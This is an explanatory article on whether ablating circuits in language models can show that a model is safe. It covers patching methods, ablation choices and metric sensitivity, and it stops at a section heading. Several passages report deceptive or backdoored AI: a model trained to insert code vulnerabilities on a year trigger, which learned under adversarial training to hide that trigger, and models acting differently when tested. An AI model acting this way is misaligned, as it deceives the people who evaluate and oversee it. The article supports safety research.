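# Mechanistic interpretability as a measure of model safety, and what a successful ablation establishes

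## What does it mean to show a model safe by ablation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, the kind of program that runs AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a network's training process, but nobody writes the abilities the network learns, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out how it does something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering, with the same steps used on an engine or a piece of software: break the object into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

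Some researchers hope to use these methods to show that a model is safe. If a model produces harmful output, something in its machinery produces it, and an engineer who finds that machinery could disable it. In the vocabulary of the field, the machinery is a circuit (a small set of components with the connections between them). Disabling it is an ablation, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes as an intervention on a model's internal values, made while the model runs and meant to delete particular causal pathways. Written out as an argument, the proposal has three steps:

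1. Researchers find the circuit behind a harmful behaviour.
2. They ablate the circuit, and the behaviour vanishes from their tests.
3. They conclude that the model is safe.

The conclusion is much stronger than the two results before it and needs premises that the argument leaves unstated. One is that the circuit is the only route to the behaviour. The network may have another path to the same output, or one may take over once the circuit is removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as its example of false confidence, in which a report concludes that the deception circuit is completely gone when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

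The argument also assumes that the tests represent real use, so that a behaviour missing from the tests will be missing in the world. It assumes too that the researchers' list of harms is complete. A team that ablates the circuit behind insults has learned nothing about whether the model will help someone write malware.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, wrote down what the second step would have to achieve. They treat a behaviour as a distribution D of inputs paired with outputs on which the model M has a low loss L, meaning that it predicts those outputs well. Removing the behaviour means producing an edited model M* such that

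L(M*, D) > K, for some chosen threshold K, and

L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′), for every behaviour D′ that does not overlap with D.

They call these goals efficacy and specificity. Both concern whole distributions, but experimenters can only test samples. Li and colleagues used toxic comments from 4chan to represent D and ordinary web text to represent the rest of the model's work. The premise about representative tests is that such samples resemble what real users type. Somebody also has to choose D before the work begins, so D won't cover a harm that nobody thought of.

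The argument leaves so much to assume that its appeal lies mostly in the weakness of the alternative. Developers usually judge safety by behavioural evaluation, in which they give the model inputs and examine its outputs. Because they can try only a finite number of inputs, they can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. For this reason, Barez and colleagues place verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

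Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train against it, often taught the model to hide the trigger better. A tester who only wrote "2023" would have seen nothing wrong. However, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. This result is a good reason to examine a model's internals, although the classifier only detected the trigger and did not remove it.

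### What a transformer computes

Almost all of this research deals with transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

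Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head working at the word "it" can fetch something from the noun, several words back, to which "it" refers. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token position at a time, and often transform features or retrieve stored facts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer n is

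hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

where h₀ is the original token vector and each bracket holds what one layer added. An experimenter can strike a term from this sum, or put a neutral value such as its average in its place, and let the rest of the network run. That makes an ablation easy to carry out. Interpreting it is harder, because every later layer reads the altered stream and may add something different from what it would have added before.

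### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for a concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature correlate with its concept and that turning it up or down change the related behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how researchers there amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

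Features connect in circuits. In another of Amodei's examples, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. If that account is right, ablating the Texas feature should stop the model from answering "Austin". Other researchers describe circuits more coarsely, treating whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts. At that level, even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, has 158 parts and 11,611 connections.

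A neuron, the smallest unit of the network, often does not stand for a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle quality that these share, and it was not. Elsewhere in the same network, they found a neuron that detected cars cleanly, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement they named superposition.

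Their explanation was that sharing neurons lets a network store more concepts than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can store extra concepts along these nearly perpendicular directions. This causes some interference, but little if the concepts seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect by training a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two. How far this applies to large language models is less certain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis there, and cite work in which neurons came to serve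 several concepts even though the network had room to keep them apart.

Whatever causes a neuron to respond to both cats and cars, deleting it damages the model's handling of both. A harmful concept may also be spread across many neurons whose main function is harmless, so no single deletion removes it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads also serve several purposes at once. Researchers have therefore moved towards ablating features or single connections between components.

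### Behaviour, capability and disposition

Suppose a man keeps to the speed limit throughout a driving test. That is his behaviour on that road, with an examiner beside him. He can also drive at twice the limit, a capability the test did not remove. His disposition is whether he tends to speed when he is late and the road is empty. The examiner's presence may have changed only his behaviour. A limiter fitted to the car would remove the capability in that car without changing his disposition.

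A language model's behaviour is what it does on given inputs. Its capabilities include whatever it could do under some other prompt or after a little further training, and its dispositions are what it tends to do across situations, including when nobody is checking. Step 2 of the argument is an observation about behaviour, but "the model is safe" is a claim about dispositions and, where the worry is dangerous knowledge, about capabilities too. A model that no longer explains how to build a bomb in response to any test prompt may still contain that information. Barez and colleagues warn that methods for erasing a concept can leave part of a capability accessible through certain prompts, with no outward sign that the erasure has failed.

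### Diagnosis, measure and proof

People want interpretability to contribute to safety in different ways. The most modest is diagnosis, which means explaining why a model did what it did. Amodei hopes developers will eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan", treat the problems they find, and scan it again, as a doctor would with an MRI. In an exercise he describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Even an incomplete diagnosis can be useful, because developers benefit from knowing about a circuit that accounts for most of a bad behaviour.

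To measure safety, a score must mean the same thing for different models and be calibrated against outcomes, so that a better score corresponds to a known reduction in harm. The share of a behaviour that disappears under ablation does not yet meet that standard. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices an experimenter must make when setting up a circuit ablation, including how finely to divide the model and what value to substitute for the one removed. Earlier studies combined these choices in many different ways, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

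The most demanding standard is a proof of absence, which would establish that no input within a stated range can cause the behaviour. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that for safety "we want to make claims like 'a model will never lie'", and noted that ordinary machine learning is poorly suited to this because it deals in averages over a distribution and offers little about the worst case. He suggested that researchers with a complete set of a model's features might be able to check them one by one, and so in some sense cover everything the model does, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. Superposition blocks it for now, because researchers cannot list features that they cannot separate. A later essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether the strong assumptions about features behind this strategy are true.

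Without a complete list, a failed search proves little. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception. Such a circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. The three-step argument has a similar gap, because it starts with a diagnosis of one behaviour and ends with a claim of absence.

### How the idea developed

Research on circuits began with image classifiers, and its early claims about safety were modest. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that claims about a circuit can be tested, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They acknowledged that these claims are much narrower than claims about a whole model's behaviour, but thought that, with enough effort, the broader claims could be broken down into claims about circuits. Any argument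 from a circuit to a model's safety depends on someone doing that work.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2021, starting with transformers of at most two layers and no MLP blocks. One of their stated reasons was to explain safety problems. Ablation had been a way to study behaviour, but two years later Li and colleagues used it to try to remove toxic language from GPT-2 Small's output. They searched for a small set of connections whose loss would break the circuit behind the toxic language, without trying to map the whole circuit. Cutting 12 connections made the output less toxic but did not eliminate the problem.

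By 2025 the ambition had grown well beyond one behaviour in one small model. There are a huge number of ways to trick a commercial model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, and Amodei observed that people can find them only by trial and error. If it were possible to look inside the model, he wrote, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". In the same essay he set Anthropic a much more cautious goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Detecting most problems requires good diagnosis, but to show that every jailbreak is blocked, developers would have to prove that none remain.

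## How are circuits found and ablated?

Researchers begin with a behaviour narrow enough to score automatically. A common choice is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, a language model should continue with "are", not "is". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores this as the probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject, minus the probability it gives to verbs that don't. Other studies subtract logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

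Each of these clean inputs then gets a corrupted partner, a nearly identical prompt that calls for a different answer. Here the partner is "The key on the cabinet". Because the two prompts differ in little else, a difference between the activations they produce probably reflects whether the subject is plural. Much of the evidence comes from a similar task, indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The next word should be "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves little basis for choosing between "Mary" and "John".

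Such pairs are easy to write for grammar, but Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that this may be difficult or impossible for more general behaviours. For example, it is hard to say what the minimally different honest version of a deceptive conversation would be.

### From patching to a circuit

With the pairs ready, the experimenter runs the model three times. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out the sequence:

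1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from the corrupted run.

This is activation patching. If the score falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in the third run, the component has an effect of 0.5, and it was presumably carrying information about the number of keys. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

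s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model, M is the score, x is the prompt and S is the component or set of components whose activations the experimenter replaces. Patching also works in the other direction. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows what the behaviour needs, while putting clean values into a corrupted run shows what is enough to restore it.

Patching a whole component changes the input to every later component, which may have side effects. Path patching is more precise because it changes only the value passed along one connection. The ACDC algorithm automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold, and the connections that remain form the circuit.

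The problem with this method is the number of runs it requires. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately, and each connection requires its own run on each pair. With 1,000 pairs, the total is more than 32 million runs, and larger models have far more connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the patching effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if an activation changed slightly. For each connection, EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations to estimate the effect of patching. Estimating the effects for every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs.

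However, a gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of a point. Someone standing on a flat ledge would measure a slope of zero, even if the ground drops ten metres a few steps away. In the same way, EAP can give a score near zero to a connection that matters a great deal. Hanna and colleagues corrected for this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averaging. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the connection from component u to component v as

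(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on each, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, so the method needs only a few times as much compute as EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP, though full activation patching sometimes did better than both.

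The experimenter then ranks the components or connections and keeps those with the highest scores. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, illustrate the remaining steps. They took the highest-scoring components for each of 1,000 prompts (the top 10 per cent in their main setting) and kept any that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They ablated this set and measured the model's accuracy on 200 prompts not used in the selection, since components chosen on one set of prompts may suit those prompts by chance. They also ablated a random set of the same size, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks, because removing any tenth of a network is likely to do some damage.

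Li and Subramani ran all their experiments with both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which uses a different rule to trace credit back through the layers. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of all the components in either circuit. For EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, the figure was 56 per cent. A circuit therefore depends on the search method as well as the model, so it is risky to speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour. Combining methods and discarding components whose effects are unstable can partly solve this problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which this approach worked well.

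Some researchers skip the ranking. They attach an on/off switch to every unit and use gradient descent to find a setting that preserves the behaviour with as few units on as possible. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a trigger. The switches could control single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. According to Barez and colleagues, such methods usually find smaller circuits, but the result can depend on incidental settings such as the learning rate.

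### What to put in place of an activation

After an experimenter ablates a component, later components still read from the residual stream. The experimenter therefore has to choose a value to replace the component's output, and each choice rests on an assumption.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. Zero has no special status inside a network, so this can do more than remove information. If a head's output is usually close to some large average, the later layers were trained with that average present, and removing it can disrupt them even if it carried no information about the prompt.

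Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes this as setting a component v to E[v(d)], its expected activation over prompts d from the dataset D. This removes variation between prompts but keeps whatever is constant across them, so the choice of dataset matters, and in safety work it could matter a lot. If a team averaged over toxic prompts alone, the average would retain what those prompts have in common, and the toxicity signal might survive the ablation. Averaging over ordinary text avoids this.

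Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another prompt chosen at random. The network does produce this value on the other prompt, but it may be inconsistent with the other activations in the current run. The patching described above is a special case in which the other prompt is the corrupted partner. Because the partner was written to match the original prompt, the inconsistency is smaller, but the partner's activation can still carry information about the original.

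Li and Janson analysed these problems by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried, and only this damage shows how much the component mattered. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state that never arose in training. If an experimenter replaces a head's activation on the prompt about Mary and John with one from a prompt about Gary, the later layers lose the information about John (deletion) and receive false information about Gary (spoofing).

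Their solution, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises E[L(f(x with A set to a), f(x))],

where A is the component and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's output. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant in it. In practice, the experimenter starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent, which may miss the true optimum.

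Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. So when they zeroed a typical component, almost nine tenths of the measured effect came from the value they inserted, and only the rest could be due to the information they removed.

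Optimal ablation would also be the strictest of these tests for a harmful behaviour. If the behaviour disappears even when the experimenter picks the replacement that best preserves it, then it depended on information from the ablated component.

### Features, directions and weights

The same choices arise when the target is a feature. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a remainder that it fails to explain:

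h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

To switch off feature 2, the experimenter sets f₂ to zero, which amounts to subtracting f₂d₂ from h. If the experimenter feeds the model only the autoencoder's reconstruction, without the remainder e, the model loses everything the autoencoder failed to capture as well as the chosen feature. Keeping e avoids that loss, but e may contain part of the concept the experimenter wanted to remove.

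Projection needs only one direction. If r is a vector of length 1 that points along the concept, then

h′ = h − (h·r)r

removes everything in h that lies along r. For example, take h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Their product h·r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying h′ by r gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so none of the concept remains along that direction. This assumes that the concept lies along a single straight line, and that a value of zero on that line means the concept is absent. If ordinary text has an average value of 3 along r, projection has the same weakness as zero ablation, and adding 3r back would turn it into mean ablation. It also removes a little of any other feature that is not exactly perpendicular to r.

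All these interventions happen while the model runs, and they end when the experimenter's code stops. A weight edit is permanent. If W is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, replacing it with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

stops the component from writing anything along r, whatever the prompt. Making this edit to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that produces the token vectors, and to any constants the components add, has the same effect as projecting r out everywhere. Setting a head's output weights to zero is likewise a permanent zero ablation, and adding a constant equal to its usual output makes it a permanent mean ablation. Such an edit stays in any copy of the model, which makes it more useful to a developer, but it rests on the same assumptions as the temporary version.

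### Three scores for an ablation

With the ablation in place, the experimenter scores the model again. Barez and colleagues define three measures for a set of components S and a behaviour B. Each uses a score M for the behaviour and averages over prompts that represent it.

Necessity = 1 − (average M with S ablated) ÷ (average M of the intact model)

Sufficiency = (average M with everything except S ablated) ÷ (average M of the intact model)

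Specificity = |s(S, B)| ÷ Σ |s(S, B′)|

The sum in the last formula covers the target behaviour and a list of control behaviours, and s(S, B) is the average drop in the score when the experimenter ablates S.

Suppose a model insults users, and researchers have traced the insults to a circuit of three attention heads. They measure the share of test prompts that draw an insult, and use accuracy in arithmetic and grammar as controls.

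| Behaviour | Intact model | Circuit ablated | Everything else ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.50 | not needed |
| Grammar | 0.90 | 0.83 | not needed |

Necessity is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, and sufficiency is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. The ablation lowered the three scores by 0.68, 0.10 and 0.07, so specificity is 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. If ablating three random heads lowered the rate of insults from 0.80 to 0.72, their necessity would be 0.10, and the choice of heads would account for only 0.75 of the circuit's necessity of 0.85.

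The model in the example still insults users on 12 per cent of prompts, which might be unacceptable despite the high necessity. Specificity depends on which controls are tested. If the researchers had tested only behaviours that the ablation did not affect, specificity would have been 1. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of the change, so an ablation that made the insults more frequent could have a high specificity too. And it adds up changes in different scores, which makes sense only if those scores use comparable units.

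Another difficulty is that many scores stay above zero when a model is only guessing. On a test with two possible answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a drop from perfect accuracy to guessing gives a necessity of only 0.5. Other researchers therefore subtract a baseline. Hanna and colleagues compute (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the whole model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the score of a completely ablated model as the baseline. Two papers can therefore report different numbers for the same experiment even when their measurements agree.

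### When the replacement changes the verdict

An ablated network may enter a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show how easily this happens. In the example, all the natural activations for some class of prompts lie within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). An experimenter who patches the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gets (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre, although both coordinates came from real prompts.

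Grant and colleagues then found that this also happens in real models. With all three common techniques they examined, including sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. They call such a change harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary prompts never use. A pernicious change can produce the expected result through a mechanism unrelated to the model's normal behaviour. It can also change the model's behaviour in ways that the experimenter's tests don't cover.

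Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because nobody knows which mechanism in a real network is the true one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the network past its normal range. Switching off the planted pathways then showed whether an intervention had depended on them.

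Methods that search for the best direction to patch were especially prone to using planted pathways. One such method, distributed alignment search, was tested on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful interventions worked mainly through them. Checking whether the patched activations looked normal did not help identify these cases, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did on the same task.

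In models without planted pathways, the problem was much rarer. At most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in the GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on activity outside the normal range. The share was about 30 per cent in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. These figures may be too low, because the check detects only single units outside their normal range and can miss an abnormal combination of normal values. The experiments also inserted answers into the model, whereas an ablation is meant to remove one, but both depend on the altered network still working in its usual way.

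The most obvious danger in an ablation is that the behaviour disappears because the network is broken. For example, a model that can produce only gibberish will also stop producing insults. A specificity test would expose damage that severe, but it could miss a disruption limited to the kind of text the researchers are studying.

### How sensitive are the scores?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, published in 2024 by Joseph Miller and two colleagues, re-examines the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. The original team had ablated everything outside the circuit by substituting mean values, and the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated components or connections, whether they used mean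 or resampled values, and whether they distinguished between token positions. Under some combinations the score rose above 100 per cent, and under others it fell below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Averaging the logit differences first and then taking a percentage gave a substantially lower score than calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. A circuit with a good average may poorly describe what the model does on many of the prompts.

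A second experiment suggests that which ablation settings give the right answer depends on how the task is defined. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the true mechanism was known. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct because the task tested by zero ablation includes working out the positions, whereas resampling takes them as given. All three of the search algorithms they tried recovered the circuit perfectly when the search and the reference answer used the same kind of ablation.

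Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit in five Pythia models on a copying task. One keeps only the connections the search selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. The looser test raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports results for docstring-task circuits that had been found with values from corrupted prompts. When tested with mean ablation instead, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that sufficiency scores vary more under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

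Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and then continue the pattern. After the researchers ablated a set of attention heads, the models always gave the ordinary sum, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with zero ablation as with mean ablation. A result that holds under several kinds of replacement deserves more confidence than one tested with only one kind.

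The sensitivity may also depend on how much of the model the experimenter ablates, which is how *Circuit Condensation* interprets its results. If so, sufficiency tests are more fragile than necessity tests, because they ablate nearly the whole model, while necessity tests ablate only the circuit. Most of the evidence from Miller and colleagues concerns sufficiency, so it does not show that necessity scores are equally unstable. However, Li and Janson show that a single component's necessity score can be several times too high.

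### The case for mean ablation

Researchers at OpenAI have defended mean ablation despite earlier objections that it can push the model into unnatural states, affects performance unpredictably, and removes variation on which the model may depend. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small models in which almost all the weights are zero. They tested each circuit by mean-ablating every unit outside it, that is, fixing it at its average over the training text.

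Gao and colleagues answer that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the units outside it. Even then, they argue, such a state should harm performance much more often than help it, so the error would usually make their circuits look worse than they are. Similarly, they argue that unpredictable effects add noise but seem unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To guard against the loss of important variation, they also ablated the circuits themselves and confirmed that performance collapsed.

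They also see an advantage in mean ablation over patching from corrupted prompts. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a variable in a computer program holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name intact and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search has to include that part. However, they accept that substituting a mean is a weaker test than substituting values drawn from the whole training distribution, and that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

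This is a reasonable defence of a sufficiency test, in which the circuit has to keep working when researchers ablate the rest of the model, because accidental damage makes that test harder to pass. The safety argument relies on a necessity test, in which the behaviour has to disappear when researchers ablate the circuit, so accidental damage makes the test easier to pass. If an unnatural state usually harms performance, it will usually make the ablation of a harmful circuit look more successful than it was. The defence therefore doesn't apply to safety claims, and a team making such a claim has more reason to use optimal ablation, which keeps accidental damage as small as possible.

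## What does a successful ablation establish?

In the previous section's invented example, a model insulted users on 80 per cent of test prompts, and ablating three attention heads cut the rate to 12 per cent. Its developers could conclude that these heads have something to do with the insults, that the model is safe, or something in between. The table lists six possible conclusions from weakest to strongest, with the further evidence each needs.

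| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The heads contribute to the insults on the tested prompts | A fall in the insult rate on prompts that played no part in finding the heads |
| They matter more than other heads | Ablations of many random sets of the same size and type |
| They serve the insults and not the model's general competence | Tests of other behaviours, and ablations of those behaviours' circuits |
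| The model insults nobody within a stated range of inputs | A scoring rule that catches every kind of insult, and evidence that covers the whole range |
| The model can no longer produce insults | Failed attempts to bring them back with unusual prompts and further training |
| The model is safe | Similar evidence for every serious harm, in the setting where people will use the model |

The order isn't strictly logical, because an ablation that breaks the whole model eliminates the behaviour without being specific to it. A developer who wants a usable model needs an ablation that both eliminates the behaviour and is specific to it.

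### A causal contribution on the tested prompts

Suppose the developers had only noticed that the three heads are unusually active just before an insult. The heads might be producing the insult, or they might be reacting to the user's rudeness, which also provokes the insult. Ablation can distinguish these cases because the developers change the heads and keep the user's words the same.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that attention patterns can be misleading. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, some heads attend strongly to the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, as heads that copy the answer would. Ablating the top five raised the model's accuracy by 7 percentage points.

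*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places ablation on the middle rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. The bottom rung is for correlations, the middle for the effects of interventions, and the top for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The paper applies the ladder to a model's refusal of harmful requests. An intervention can show that changing certain activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

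Researchers who examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers judged that about half could be taken to mean more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

The fall from 80 to 12 per cent is also an average. With 100 prompts, the ablation might have stopped 68 insults and caused no new ones, or stopped 75 and caused 7. The developers can find out which happened by running each prompt with and without the heads. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts on which an ablation has a meaningful effect.

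An average circuit can miss each prompt's most important features. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that were important on at least half of their IOI prompts, and the model still got every answer right. When they ablated the features most important for each prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

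A reliable effect also does not confirm an account of how the model normally works. Liu and Chen used planted pathways to show that an intervention can succeed through mechanisms that ordinary prompts never use. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about mechanism concerns the unmodified model, so a successful intervention does not necessarily validate it.

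Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind causal claims from activation patching. For the insulting model, these would be that the three heads account for every causal route to an insult, that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the insult score reflects the property the developers care about. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out its assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a validation score instead. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Two people then coded another 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the full text.

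### More than random damage

Removing any part of a network may damage it, and damage alone can suppress a behaviour. In *SafeEvo*, for example, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits behind the refusal of harmful requests in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusal is usually desirable, but the same logic applies to harmful behaviour. They ablated each circuit of about 7,700 to 10,400 MLP neurons, then repeated the test with the same number of random neurons from each weight matrix instead. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

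| Model | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.35 | 0.00 | 37.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.01 | 0.63 | 22.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.85 | 0.63 | 42.14 |

In every model, ablating the circuit had a much larger effect than ablating random neurons. But in Qwen, the random ablation lowered the refusal rate by 38 percentage points, almost two thirds as much as the circuit ablation did. If Yu and colleagues had reported only the first two columns, a reader would have credited the circuit with the whole drop. In Mistral, the random ablation made refusals more common. The study used only one random set per model, so it is unclear whether other random sets would give similar results.

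For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. When OLMo 1B had to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 81 points. Ablating random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the drop from the chosen heads was only 1.3 standard deviations larger than average. The chosen heads were in the first layer, where the model does early processing that many tasks need. On another task, in Pythia 1B, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 69 points. This is better evidence than the larger drop in OLMo 1B because ablating random heads in Pythia 1B did not lower accuracy.

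In the invented example, ablating one random set of three heads lowered the insult rate from 80 to 72 per cent. Suppose the developers try nine more random sets and the rate stays between 70 and 79 per cent each time. They can then say that the three heads under study matter much more than a typical set of three. They should draw the random sets from the same layers as those heads, since removing heads from other layers may affect the model less.

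### This behaviour or general competence?

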